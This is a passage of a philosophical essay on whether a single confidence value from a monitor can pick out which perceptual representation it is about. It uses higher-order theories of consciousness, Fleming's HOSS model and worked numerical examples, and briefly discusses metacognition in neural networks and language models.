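# Which Internal State a Single Confidence Value Is About

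## Confidence, self-monitoring and higher-order theories of consciousness

Higher-order theories of consciousness, in philosophy and neuroscience, hold that a perception, thought or feeling is conscious only if the person who has it also represents, in some way, having it. Seeing an apple requires a brain state that represents the apple, and seeing it consciously also requires a state that represents the seeing. Some recent versions treat this additional state as a kind of quality check, in which one part of the brain assesses how reliable its sensory signals are, and a perception becomes conscious when it is marked as reliable. Psychologists study related abilities under the name of metacognition, usually with confidence ratings, in which people state how sure they are that an answer they have just given is correct.

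One problem with this picture is that a single confidence value does not show which internal state it is about. Suppose a person, animal or machine looks at a screen with a clear red dot on the left and a faint tilted line on the right. The observer's visual system represents both at the same time, and another part of the system assesses these representations and produces one number, 0.75. That number could be a rather low rating for the dot, a generous one for the line, or a summary of the two. If a rating of 0.75 is enough to make a perception conscious, then whether the observer consciously sees the dot, the line or both depends on which of them the rating applies to.

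The states that represent the dot and the line are first-order representations, meaning internal states that represent something in the world. A higher-order representation is an internal state that represents another of the system's own internal states. Brown, Lau and LeDoux draw the same distinction in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*. For vision, they locate first-order representations in the visual areas of the cortex, where lines, colours and motion can drive the neurons directly, and associate higher-order ones with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. A higher-order representation need not be elaborate. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) give examples of what one might encode, such as how strong a first-order signal is, whatever its content, how much noise it contains, or whether it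 came from outside or from the system's own activity.

The monitor is the part of a system that assesses the system's first-order representations and outputs the result. Its output may be a confidence value, a single number for the degree to which something is reliable or likely to be correct. A tag is whatever the monitor attaches to a first-order representation to mark it as reliable or not, and that representation is the tag's target. These definitions don't guarantee that a monitor's output has a target. If a system represents both a dot and a line, for example, a confidence value of 0.75 becomes a tag only when something attaches it to one of those representations.

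Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, argues that the brain needs a monitor because neurons fire for many reasons besides the presence of the thing they usually signal. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously at rates as high as a real face produces. When people hold objects in memory while the screen is empty, researchers can still read the objects' identities and locations from activity in visual areas. Expecting a stimulus can activate its representation before it appears. The brain needs some way to tell such activity apart from real perception, so that the person doesn't believe the thing is there. Michel suggests that the monitor combines several cues, the most important perhaps being how far current activity rises above the usual level of noise. This would matter most for a signal like the faint line on the right.

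### The claim that conscious states are states one represents

Higher-order theorists usually start from what they call the transitivity principle. In the version given by Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, a mental state is conscious only if its owner is "appropriately aware" of being in it. They note that it would be odd to claim to be in pain while wholly unaware of it. The word "appropriately" excludes roundabout knowledge, because the awareness has to seem direct. If a trusted friend tells me that I am jealous, I may come to know it, but that does not make the jealousy a conscious feeling.

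Perception without awareness provides a good part of the motivation for higher-order theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes drivers who "come to" after miles on automatic pilot. They must have been seeing the road, or they would have crashed, yet they were apparently not conscious of much of it. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but still guess well above chance about what is there. Higher-order theorists explain both cases by the absence of a higher-order representation. First-order theorists reject this explanation, and the dispute is unresolved. Some of them hold that a first-order state is conscious when it is available to the rest of the mind, with no need for a representation of that state.

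Most higher-order theorists hold that the higher-order state is not itself conscious in ordinary perception, because otherwise it would need a further state to represent it, and so on without end. Most of them also do not identify consciousness with confidence. Brown and colleagues note that people are aware of giving a confidence rating but typically don't notice the processes that make a perception conscious. Confidence ratings are still useful evidence, since magnetic stimulation that disturbs prefrontal activity linked to conscious perception also affects explicit metacognition, which suggests that the two share mechanisms. But the 0.75 in the scene is the monitor's output, and the observer may never say it aloud or even have access to it.

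### Four versions

Higher-order theories differ in how much the higher-order state contains. A rich state repeats the content of its target, and a sparse one does not. *Higher order overview*, from the television series Closer to Truth, describes a similar contrast drawn by the philosopher Ned Block, between an approach in which a thought codes the perceptual content a second time and one in which the higher-order state has no perceptual content of its own.

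The philosopher David Rosenthal takes the higher-order state to be a thought, usually unconscious, that one is in a certain mental state. In the scene, it would be something like "I am seeing a red dot on the left". The thought arises without any inference that the person is aware of making. Its content is rich and includes the redness in the visual state, but in a different format, because thoughts are made of concepts and have no sensory quality.

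Richard Brown defends the higher-order representation of a representation theory, or HOROR, in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*. The higher-order state again resembles a thought, with a content such as "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red". Brown departs from Rosenthal by giving the experience's feel, the "what it is like" that philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, to the higher-order state. The content of that state then distinguishes an experience of red from one of green, so it has to be rich. In *A HOROR Theory for Introspective Consciousness*, Renero and Brown extend the view to introspection and claim that this also accounts for which specific mental state a given higher-order representation represents.

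The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposed perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), and Michel has developed it further. In this theory, the higher-order state is the output of a monitor. It refers to a first-order state through something like a pointer in a computer program, and indicates whether that state reflects the world as it is now. For the dot, the output would amount to "that state reflects the world". This output is sparse because it doesn't represent red or dots.

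In the higher-order state space (HOSS) model, which the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming proposes in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2020), the higher-order state is a single value on a scale from absent to present. It gives the probability that the layers below hold any perceptual content, but leaves out what that content is. It is even sparser than the state in PRM because it does not refer to a particular first-order state. Fleming's stated aim is to explain how people arrive at reports such as "I am aware of X", and he treats the idea that consciousness itself depends on the same mechanism as a stronger reading of his model.

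The choice between rich and sparse higher-order states depends partly on how much processing each requires. If higher-order thoughts must represent every conscious detail of a view over a city, with its trees, roads, cars and changing colours, the brain must produce either an enormous number of them or a few enormously complex ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this objection, which Peter Carruthers pressed at length, and judges that it has not refuted the theory. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that people are aware of much less detail than they suppose. For example, someone can see a grove of trees at the edge of vision as a group, without making out separate shapes and colours. A sparse state avoids most of the extra processing because the detail is already in the first-order state and does not need copying.

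The thought "I am seeing a red dot on the left" fits the dot's representation but not the line's, so its content at least helps to pick out a target. A sparse state lacks such a description, and the value 0.75 fits both representations equally well. However, a rich state's description can be wrong. Weisberg and Rosenthal accept that someone whose visual system represents green could have a higher-order thought of seeing red, and that what it is like for this person would then be like seeing red. They also doubt that a state as sparse as PRM's is enough to make anyone appropriately aware of a perception, and they note that Lau himself does not endorse the transitivity principle. Both kinds of state have problems, but the problem of which state a tag is about falls mainly on the sparse views.

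### Why it matters for artificial systems

A neural network that classifies images commonly ends with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores for the possible answers into positive numbers that add up to one. If it gives "red dot" 0.75, engineers often read that as the network's confidence in that answer. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, find it unclear whether this is enough for the kind of representation that higher-order theories require. Confidence is very easy to compute, and in their view a softmax score lacks "aboutness", the property of being about something.

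They raise a related difficulty for any loose definition of higher-order representation. Suppose one layer of a network turns an input *x* into a representation *y*, and the next layer turns *y* into *z*. Then *z* is in some sense a representation of a representation, but it is also just another representation of *x*, reached in two steps instead of one. If that counted as higher-order, nearly every layer of every deep network would qualify. They propose requiring that a higher-order representation capture the process that turns inputs into first-order representations. One can doubt this remedy and still accept that being computed from a state is not obviously the same as being about it.

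The issue becomes practical when people propose to build conscious machines or assess existing machines for consciousness. Michel, following a thought experiment of Lau's, imagines a robot with colour sensors, a general system for forming beliefs, and a monitor between them. When the monitor marks a red signal as reflecting the world, the robot is strongly disposed to believe that something red is there, even if it knows otherwise. He suggests that such a robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious artificial system would look like. If this robot were shown the dot and the line and its monitor put out only 0.75, the belief system could not determine which of the two to believe in. Michel's robot avoids this problem because its monitor's output refers to a particular signal, which a plain confidence score does not.

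*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework with seven computational indicators of consciousness. One is meta-cognition, meaning higher-order processes that monitor, model and control lower-level ones. Chandaria and colleagues find little of it in current language models on architectural grounds. These models have no separate system that evaluates their reasoning, and their statements of uncertainty do not reliably track their actual uncertainty. Emerging evidence suggests that they can report on some of their internal states, though unreliably. How much weight an assessor should give these findings depends heavily on prior commitments. Under different illustrative assumptions, the framework's probability that a current language model is conscious runs from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues present this range as showing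 sensitivity to assumptions, not as an estimate. Their short description of meta-cognition does not settle how an assessor who counts self-monitoring as evidence should treat a system that computes one overall score while thousands of internal representations are active.

### A similar problem in vision

Vision scientists have long worked on a question of much the same form, called the binding problem. Some neurons respond mainly to colour and others mainly to orientation or shape. If the line in the scene is grey, the signals for red, grey, round and tilted are all active together, and a list of them alone does not show that red goes with round. A wrong pairing would make the observer see a grey dot and a red line.

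In both binding and assigning a confidence value, the system has a list of items and must work out which belong together. Attention and the timing of neural activity are candidate solutions to both problems. Binding joins one first-order content to another, such as red to the dot, and the result represents an object in the world, so anyone can check it by looking at the screen. A confidence of 0.75 concerns a state of the observer rather than the dot or the line, and looking at the screen cannot show which state.

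Binding features to the right objects and determining which representation a confidence value is about are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. An observer may correctly represent a red dot on the left and a grey tilted line on the right, yet have a single confidence value of 0.75 that is about neither one in particular. Someone who glimpses the screen may instead be very sure of having seen red but have no idea whether the dot or the line was red. The confidence is then clearly about the representation of the colour, even though binding has failed.

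Fleming comes close to connecting the two questions. He writes that becoming aware of a red, tilted object may depend on learning an abstract state of presence that is "not bound up with" being red or tilted. His example has one object with both features, so a general signal of presence can hardly be about the wrong object. In the scene with the dot and the line, it could be, because there are two objects.

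## What one number leaves open when several states are active

A general signal of presence has an obvious target when the observer represents only one object, but not when the dot and the line are both in view.

1. Several first-order representations are active at the same time, and the monitor assesses more than one of them.
2. The monitor outputs a single value, and the rest of the system uses it only as a degree, so that a higher value means "more reliable" and nothing else.
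3. The same value can arise whichever of the representations is the reliable one.
4. Therefore the value alone does not fix which representation it is about.

A single confidence value doesn't determine which representation it is about. Sometimes the dot's representation is reliable and sometimes the line's, and a tag for reliability should go to whichever is reliable. When the value is the same in both cases, something else must determine its target. Higher-order theorists need to know what that is, because on their view the target is what becomes conscious.

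There is little reason to doubt that many first-order representations are active at once, since the memories, expectations and noise in Michel's examples can all accompany ordinary perception. Researchers can even decode features of an earlier image from activity in visual areas when the person is probably not keeping those features in memory. Some signals are too weak or too brief to reach the monitor, and others, such as those of the cells that carry information out of the eye, probably have no direct connection to it. But the argument requires only that two signals reach the monitor.

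### Mean, maximum and product

The reliability of a representation is the probability that it is correct. Suppose it is 0.95 for the dot and 0.55 for the line. A monitor with one output has to turn these two numbers into one. The table shows four ways to do this, with the result before and after the dot and the line swap reliabilities.

| Aggregate | Dot 0.95, line 0.55 | Dot 0.55, line 0.95 | What the value could be about |
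|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | The whole scene: the share of it that is likely to be correct |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | The best item |
| Product | 0.52 | 0.52 | The whole scene: the chance that both items are correct |
| One minus the chance that both are wrong | 0.98 | 0.98 | At least one item |

The last two rows assume that errors about the dot and errors about the line are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that both are correct can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.55, and the chance that at least one is correct can be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.

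Unlike the others, the maximum equals the reliability of one particular item, so it came from a definite state. But the value 0.95 doesn't show which state that was, and it carries almost no information about the other item, whose reliability could be 0.10 or 0.90. The mean is ambiguous in a further way, since it is also 0.75 when the dot and the line each have a reliability of 0.75.

All four aggregates ignore the order of the items. A monitor that weights the items unequally can give the original and swapped scenes different values, but it still gives the same value to some different pairs of reliabilities. If the dot has a weight of 0.7 and the line a weight of 0.3, the original scene yields 0.83 and the swapped scene 0.67. But 0.83 also results when both reliabilities are 0.83, and when the dot's is 0.77 and the line's is 0.97, in which case the line is the more reliable of the two. Changing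 the weights only changes which pairs share a value. No continuous function of two quantities gives a different result for every pair, so any monitor that combines reliabilities continuously into one value will have this problem.

### A worked case from Fleming's model

The HOSS model is useful here because Fleming specifies exactly how its single value comes about. *W* is a list of the relative probabilities of *N* possible percepts, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, together with a state *w*₀ for no percept at all. *A* is one number, the probability that something is present. *X* is the sensory data. Each possible percept produces data scattered around its own mean, in the bell-shaped pattern of a normal distribution. The model computes the probability of presence as follows:

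P(A | X) ∝ Σ_W P(A) P(W | A) P(X | W)

To evaluate "present", the model takes each possible percept, multiplies its probability given that something is there by the probability of the data given that percept, and adds up the results. It does the same for "absent", which has only *w*₀ under it, and then scales the two so that they sum to one. The addition over *W* is where the identity of the percept drops out. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* accordingly describes awareness in this model as a one-dimensional variable of a higher order than the variable that tracks perceptual contents. A second equation, which sums over *A* instead, gives the probability of each percept:

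P(W | X) ∝ Σ_A P(A) P(W | A) P(X | W)

Fleming's simulations use two possible stimuli, striped patterns that tilt to the left or to the right, and data with two entries, for how strongly the left-tilt and right-tilt features are active. In the simulation of awareness reports, the mean is [1.5 0.5] for a left tilt, [0.5 1.5] for a right tilt and [0.5 0.5] when there is no stimulus. The covariance is the identity matrix, which means that each entry varies independently with a variance of one. The priors are flat, so presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, and so are the two tilts if something is present. With these settings the equation for *A* reduces to a short formula for the odds of presence, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two entries of the data:

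odds of presence = (e^(x₁ − 1) + e^(x₂ − 1)) / 2

The formula stays the same when *x*₁ and *x*₂ change places, so the model gives the same probability of presence for a left tilt and an equally strong right tilt. The table shows this for four inputs, with probabilities rounded to two places.

| Data X | Present | Left tilt | Right tilt | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2 0] | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
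| [0 2] | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| [1.43 1.43] | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| [2 2] | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

An output of 0.61 can come from good evidence for a left tilt, equally good evidence for a right tilt, or middling evidence that favours neither. With the input [2 2], presence is more probable than in those three cases, but confidence in the identity of the stimulus, which Fleming measures as the larger of the two tilt probabilities, is only 0.37.

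The published model cannot represent two patterns on the screen at once. The states of *W* exclude one another, so the stimulus tilts left, tilts right or is missing. Strong activity in both features, as in [2 2], only makes it uncertain which tilt is the true one. Strictly speaking, the simulation does not contain the problem of the dot and the line, because it never has two percepts at once. It shows that the value of *A* does not identify the percept that explains the data, but it does not show that *A* is ambiguous between two percepts that are both correct.

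Such a case is easy to add, and Fleming expects the real state space to be multidimensional and hierarchical. Suppose *W* has one more state, "both tilts", with a mean of [1.5 1.5] and the same prior probability as either tilt alone. The probability of presence is then 0.58 for [2 0] and [0 2], and 0.81 for [2 2], where "both tilts" becomes the most probable state, at 0.47. The larger model can represent two patterns together, but it still outputs one value for presence, which does not apply to either pattern separately.

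Some experimental evidence supports keeping *A* and *W* apart. In *A Hierarchical Structure for Perceptual Awareness in the Human Brain*, Dijkstra, Warrington and colleagues (2023) asked people to categorise a target that could be a face, a house or only noise. Before each target, a cue's shape gave the probability that anything would appear, and its colour showed whether a face or a house was more likely. A yellow circle, for example, meant that probably nothing would appear, but that anything that did would probably be a house. This let the researchers vary expectations about presence and content separately. They used the HOSS model to calculate how much each trial should change a person's beliefs at each level.

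The 36 participants responded more slowly when the model predicted a large change in belief about either content or presence. The two effects did not detectably interact. Twenty-seven of these people then did a version of the task in a brain scanner without making reports. Activity in the early visual cortex reflected violated expectations about content, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, reflected violated expectations about presence.

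This is decent evidence that the brain determines whether something is there partly separately from what it is. Activity patterns in both regions also varied with the exact kind of violation and with whether the other expectation had failed, so the prefrontal signal may carry more information than a single degree. Dijkstra and colleagues presented at most one face or house per trial, so their results can't show how a signal of presence would be linked to one of two things.

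### How much information a target takes

Suppose eight first-order representations are active and the monitor's approval applies to exactly one of them. Identifying that one takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. If the approval may apply to any number of them, from none to all eight, there are 256 possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes eight bits.

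A confidence value with a hundred distinguishable levels carries up to 6.6 bits, more than the 3 needed to identify one of eight states. But a value that works purely as a degree uses all of that capacity to express how reliable something is, leaving none to identify which state it is about. Expressing one degree and naming its target would take about 9.6 bits, and expressing a separate degree for each of the eight states would take about 53.

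These figures assume that nothing else favours one target over another. If the dot is the target four times out of five and the other seven representations share the remaining cases equally, identifying the target takes about 1.3 bits on average. If the target is always the dot, identifying it takes no bits, because the rest of the system can have this assumption built in. A monitor with a fixed target can therefore report only a degree of confidence, but this is not enough when the target varies from moment to moment.

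### Hiding the target in the digits

One objection is that a single number can hold any amount of information. The monitor could use the first two decimal places for the degree of reliability and the third for the target. Then 0.751 would mean "reliability 0.75, state one" (the dot, say), and 0.752 would mean "reliability 0.75, state two" (the line). With more decimal places, it could list the reliability of every active representation. If this encoding is allowed, the value does identify its target, and the argument fails.

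The objection is correct, so the argument holds only if the system uses the value solely as a degree. In such a system, 0.752 means slightly more reliable than 0.751, and a process that compares the value with a threshold of 0.7 treats the two alike. To recover the target, another process would have to split the number after the second decimal place and look up the last digit. The output would then have two parts that share one number, and the part that identifies the target would not be the degree.

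Storing a target's identity in the third decimal place would also be unreliable, because neurons are noisy. A disturbance of about 0.01 would barely alter a degree of 0.75 but would scramble that digit. A monitor could instead use the range from 1 to 2 for the dot and from 2 to 3 for the line, so that 1.95 and 2.55 stood for reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. This encoding would survive small disturbances, but in this example the larger number belongs to the less reliable item, so a later process that took higher numbers to mean greater reliability would rank the two items in the wrong order.

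Whether a brain signal or network output works purely as a degree is an empirical question that plotting it as a single line does not settle. The awareness state in the HOSS model clearly works this way, because Fleming lets it vary only between absent and present. For an actual population of prefrontal neurons, one would have to check whether other parts of the brain use anything besides the overall level.

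### Treating the whole scene as the target

A different reply is that 0.75 is about everything the observer currently represents. People seem to experience scenes rather than lists of separate items, and a monitor might rate its current overall interpretation of the world as one thing. The line's faintness would then be part of what the observer sees and would not need a separate low rating. On this view, the value is unambiguous because it is about the whole scene.

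This fits the HOSS model surprisingly well, because *A* concerns the lower layers as a whole. The model also treats absence as a single state. Fleming argues that being unaware of a circle is much like being unaware of a square, so a judgment of "absent" does not need a more specific target.

With a single confidence value, either all the active states become conscious or none do. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If the monitor takes the mean, the dot and the line pass together at 0.75, and the line is conscious only because the clear dot raises the mean. Add a third item with a reliability of 0.40 and the mean falls to 0.63, so the observer is no longer conscious of the clear dot because something faint has appeared elsewhere. Other aggregates also have odd consequences. With the product, a scene of ten clear items, each with a reliability of 0.95, scores only 0.60 and fails. With the chance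 that at least one item is correct, ten items of 0.20 each score 0.89 and pass, although on average only two of them are really there.

Ordinary vision does not appear to use one confidence value for the whole scene. Blindsight is a clear counterexample, because patients who deny seeing anything in one part of the visual field still consciously see the rest. If the brain had only one value for everything it represented, the two areas could not differ like this. A defender could reply that the monitor has no access to signals from the blind area, so the value covers only the part of the scene that reaches it. That may well be true, but then the route into the monitor, rather than the number, determines which representations the value applies to.

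The whole-scene reply also defeats the monitor's purpose in Michel's theory, which is to distinguish the dot from memories, expectations and noise active at the same moment. A single verdict on all these states would either accept the remembered objects along with the dot or reject the dot along with them. The reply therefore suits a detector that only has to establish whether anything is there, but fits poorly with a theory in which the monitor selects which perceptions to believe.

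### Letting something else supply the target

The argument shows that the value does not identify its target, but the value may still have one. A thermometer reading of 21 degrees is about the room the thermometer hangs in, even though the number doesn't indicate which room that is. Similarly, a confidence value of 0.75 could be about the dot because of something other than its size. Much of the philosophical work on what makes one thing refer to another concerns what that something might be.

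In the HOSS model, the probabilities over *W* are the obvious candidate for supplying what *A* leaves open. A system that has both can combine them. For the input [0 2], it would assign a probability of 0.61 to something being present, and right tilt would be by far the most probable content, at 0.53 against 0.07 for left. Fleming suggests something close to this. He thinks that inference about the higher-order state may be necessary but not sufficient for awareness, and that lower-order states clearly contribute to perceptual experience. He calls this a variant of the "joint determination" view, which Lau and Brown have defended.

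The combination works well when only one percept can be correct at a time, because "something is present" and "it is probably a right tilt" are then almost certainly about the same thing. It works less well for the dot and the line. A system might have a presence value of 0.75 and a list of contents on which both items score highly, and pairing the two would make the whole scene the target. The system could instead calculate a separate presence value for each object, but it would no longer give a single number. Or the monitor could judge one item at a time, in which case when a value appears would help to determine what it is about.

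The question a person is asked can also determine which state a confidence value is about. Fleming points out that an experimenter may ask about a word, about a number, or about whether anything appeared, and the answers refer to different subsets of what the person perceives. His equation for *A* answers only whether anything appeared. To answer a question about one item, a system would have to add up the probabilities of only those percepts that include it. In the simulation with the input [2 0], the probability is 0.53 for "is there a left tilt?" and 0.61 for "is there anything?" You can't tell from 0.53 alone which question it answers, but the person knows which question they heard, so they can attach the answer to the left tilt.

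For a theory of consciousness, a value must have a target, and the rest of the system must be able to act on that fact. A thermostat wired to the radiator in its own room meets both requirements without any label, since its reading can affect only that radiator. Another thermostat might average the temperatures of two rooms and send the result to both radiators. If one room is at 15 degrees and the other at 25, it registers 20, whichever room is the cold one. An engineer could trace the wires and correctly say that the reading is about both rooms, but the cold room would still get no more heat than the warm one.

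## What makes a confidence value about one state and not another

Most philosophical proposals about what makes a higher-order state about one first-order representation and not another fall under three accounts. On a description account, the higher-order state is about whichever first-order representation fits its content, much as "the tallest person here" refers to whoever happens to be tallest. On a causal account, it is about the representation that produced it, as a photograph is of the person who stood in front of the camera. On a containment account, the first-order representation is part of the higher-order state, like a quoted word inside a sentence. A fourth option is a pointer, which stores an address for its target.

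Three hard cases show how the accounts differ. In the first, the screen shows two identical red dots, one on each side, and the higher-order state is about only the left one. In the second, one wire runs to the monitor from the representation of a dot and another from the representation of a line, and someone swaps the two wires. In the third, the higher-order state occurs without the first-order representation that normally accompanies it. It helps to apply each account first to a rich state, such as the thought "I am seeing a red dot", and then to a bare confidence value of 0.75.

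### Description

In Rosenthal's theory, a higher-order thought picks out a state by describing it. Weisberg notes in a 2020 handbook chapter that comparative concepts like "lighter than" let such a thought single out many shades. But when someone sees two identical red dots, "I am seeing a red dot" fits the representations of both. The obvious fix is to add the dot's location to the description. Rosenthal already suggests something like this for creatures without language, which he thinks could refer to their sensory states by position in the sensory field.

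Adding the location works for two dots but is harder to apply to many. In an example of Fred Dretske's that Weisberg discusses, people look at thirteen similar spots, later look at twelve of them, and often notice no difference. Dretske concluded that they had consciously seen the thirteenth spot without being conscious of their experience of it. Weisberg answers that people can be conscious of a state without being conscious of it in every respect. They may not be conscious of it as the one that makes the two displays different, for instance. A thought like "I am seeing a scatter of spots" would be enough to make them conscious of the state, but that thought is about the group, not about the representation of any single spot.

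Location can't determine which state a confidence value is about when the competing representations share a location. Someone who has just seen a red dot on the left and expects it to return may have a memory, an expectation and a current perception of a red dot on the left, all active in visual areas. The description "red dot on the left" fits all three, and this is the kind of situation for which Michel thinks the brain needs a monitor. Adding "which I am seeing now" to the description wouldn't help, because the monitor has to work out whether a state is a current perception and so can't rely on that fact to find its target.

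Matey (2006) finds a related ambiguity in Rosenthal's theory. She suggests that he sometimes uses "mental state" for a type of state, such as seeing red, and sometimes for a token, one particular occurrence of that type. The identical dots pose no difficulty if he means types, because the two representations are of the same type and the thought can be about either, but if he means tokens, the thought has to be about one in particular.

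Swapping the wires does not change which state a description fits. A strong signal from the line now triggers the thought "I am seeing a red dot", but the thought is still about the dot's representation, which had no part in producing it. If the dot has vanished from the screen, the thought fits nothing and seems to have no target. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the thinker always exists, since the thought has the form "I, myself, am in such a state", and that the thinker will always have other mental states for the thought to describe wrongly. In his chapter, Weisberg adds that the thought could at least misdescribe itself.

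Allowing a thought to be about a state it doesn't fit may keep the thought from being about nothing, but it weakens description as a way of selecting a target. When several such states are active, something other than fit has to determine which one the thought is about.

A confidence value of 0.75 on its own amounts at most to the description "something is reliable to degree 0.75". If the monitor got this value by averaging 0.95 for the dot and 0.55 for the line, the description fits neither. If a memory of a face happens to have a reliability of 0.75, the description fits that memory, even though the monitor did not use it to calculate the value.

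### Causal connection

On a causal account, a higher-order state is about whichever state produced it, just as a photograph is of one identical twin and not her sister because only one of them stood in front of the camera. With two identical dots, if the left dot's representation produced the higher-order state, the state is about that representation and doesn't need to describe where the dot is. The account also distinguishes a perception of a dot from a memory of a dot in the same place. Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, describes the condition that things cause their representations as the core of most attempts to explain representation in terms that natural science can accept.

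Weisberg and Rosenthal give causation a more limited role. Critics ask why awareness of a mental state should make it conscious when awareness of a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. Part of their answer is that mental states, unlike rocks, can trigger the right kind of awareness in us. Causation thus limits which things can become conscious, and the thought's content determines which of them does.

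One difficulty is that the higher-order state results from a chain of causes. The dot on the screen affects the eye, the eye affects the visual areas, and the visual areas affect the monitor. Causation alone therefore does not make the monitor's output about the activity in the visual areas rather than the dot. Kanai and colleagues raised much the same difficulty for the layers of a network.

In the swapped-wires case, causal and description accounts disagree about which representation a thought is about. When the line's representation triggers the thought "I am seeing a red dot", the causal account says the thought is about the line's representation and is false. On the description account, it is about the dot's representation. Neither answer is obviously right, partly because the thought's effects also matter. If the thought still leads the person to believe the dot is there, the line's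 representation caused it, but its effect concerns the dot's representation.

On some theories, a state's effects help determine what it is about. *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought* (Picciuto, 2011) describes Peter Carruthers's view that the content of a mental state depends partly on how later systems can use it. This view would favour the dot in the swapped-wires case. Picciuto objects that a later system might use a state wrongly and so give it higher-order content that doesn't match what it represents.

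When the target is missing, what the thought is about depends on whether the actual cause or the usual cause counts. If noise in the monitor produces the thought "I am seeing a red dot", the actual cause is that noise, but it is strange to say the thought is about noise. The usual cause is more plausible because it allows the thought to be mistaken. The thought is then about the kind of state that normally produces such thoughts, and no such state is present this time. But the usual cause is a type of state, so it doesn't pick out a particular state in the way that the cause of a photograph picks out a particular object. The two dots may well produce states of the same type, and the usual cause separates them only if the monitor has a different output for each place.

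An aggregate confidence value is hard to assign to one state because it has several causes. It might be about whichever representation affects it most. To compare their effects, we could start with the dot at 0.95 and the line at 0.55, then raise one by 0.04 while holding the other fixed.

| Aggregate | Rise in the value when the dot rises | Rise in the value when the line rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.020 | 0.020 |
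| Maximum | 0.040 | 0 |
| Product | 0.022 | 0.038 |

Suppose a single confidence value is computed from the reliabilities of two items, a dot and a less reliable line, and is about whichever item's reliability affects it more. If the value is the mean, the two items tie. If it is the maximum, it depends only on the dot, so it is about the dot. If it is the product, it responds more to the line, because a change in either item's reliability counts in proportion to the reliability of the other. A high product would then always be mainly about the weaker item, which is a poor fit for a theory of consciousness that treats confidence as endorsing a state.

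Even with the maximum, the belief system can't use the target, because the 0.95 it receives stays the same when the dot and the line swap reliabilities.

### Containment

The sentence *"Swan" has four letters* contains the word it is about, so nobody needs a description or a causal history to know which word is meant. Coleman proposes that brains do something similar with perceptions. On his account, a higher-order thought is a kind of frame, roughly "This state is present: '——'", and the visual state itself fills the gap. The frame supplies awareness, and the visual state supplies all the colours and shapes. He compares this to a picture frame in a gallery, which can only display the picture it encloses.

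Picciuto had already proposed a version in which the frame works like the word "this" and refers to the state it holds. Coleman thinks reference is unnecessary, because something already present needs nothing to stand for it. Neither offers a worked-out mechanism. Picciuto accepts that one brain state need not literally sit inside another, just as a printer could mark quotations by underlining them. He requires only that the first-order state be a constituent of the thought.

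Uriah Kriegel's self-representational theory also makes the first-order state part of a larger one. The theory can't simply have a perception represent itself if representations must be caused by what they represent, because nothing causes itself. Kriegel therefore divides the conscious state into two parts. The higher-order part represents the sensory part directly and the whole state indirectly, just as a painting of the front of a house also represents the house.

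Containment can handle the case of the identical dots. If the frame contains the left dot's representation and not the right dot's, the thought is about the left one, however similar the two are. That leaves the question of how the left one got into the frame. Coleman says that a sensory state typically causes the frame to embed it, and he tentatively suggests that the frame is prefrontal activity and that connections from the visual cortex bring visual activity into it. So a causal route still selects the representation, but those connections presumably carry signals about both dots.

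Swapping the wires can put the wrong state into the frame, but the frame is still about whichever state it displays. Coleman's frame has no place for a degree of reliability. If a monitor adds one, the thought becomes "This state is reliable to degree 0.95: '——'", and the degree and the embedded state may arrive by different routes. If someone then swaps only the wires that carry the degrees, the frame displays the faint line with the dot's 0.95 attached, so the tag is certainly about the line but gives the wrong degree.

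Coleman holds that a person has no experience at all if the first-order state is missing, because awareness has to be of something and an empty frame contains nothing to be aware of. He considers the objection that liars can quote people who never spoke. He replies that ordinary quotation uses a stand-in for the original remark, which leaves room for error, whereas his frames display the first-order state itself.

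Kriegel argues for the same result by treating the conscious state as a complex, which exists only while its parts stand in the right relation. A friendship is a complex in this sense, because it ends when the friends fall out even though both of them survive. Coleman doubts that Kriegel can claim this. An employee who didn't know that Steve Jobs had just left Apple could still represent the company with a picture of him, so indirect representation can outlast the loss of the part it goes through. The higher-order part might then represent the whole state, itself included, after the sensory part has gone. Weisberg and Rosenthal raise the same objection more simply by asking why the higher-order part could not become active on its own.

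Kriegel suggests that nearly simultaneous firing in visual and prefrontal areas might join the two parts. Picciuto replies that a state representing a circle could then combine with a higher-order state that represents it as representing a square. Although shared timing may well link two states, it does not ensure that the higher-order state represents the other correctly.

On this account, a number alone has no target because it contains no first-order state. The value 0.75 could be combined with the dot's representation, and a group of neurons that carried both a content and its uncertainty would be a natural way to do this, but the result is more than a number. If the monitor has only the mean of the dot's and the line's reliabilities, the combination has to include the representations of both, and the single value applies to the pair.

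### Whether the target has to exist

Many higher-order theorists deny the assumption made so far, that a higher-order state needs a target. Gottlieb (2021), in *The Higher-Order Map Theory of Consciousness*, distinguishes two readings of higher-order thought theory. On the relational reading, a particular perceptual state is conscious if and only if a suitable higher-order thought represents it, so the perceptual state has to exist. On the non-relational reading, a person is conscious if and only if they have a suitable higher-order thought, and the thought's content wholly determines what the experience is like. A first-order state normally causes the thought, but the experience would be the same without that state.

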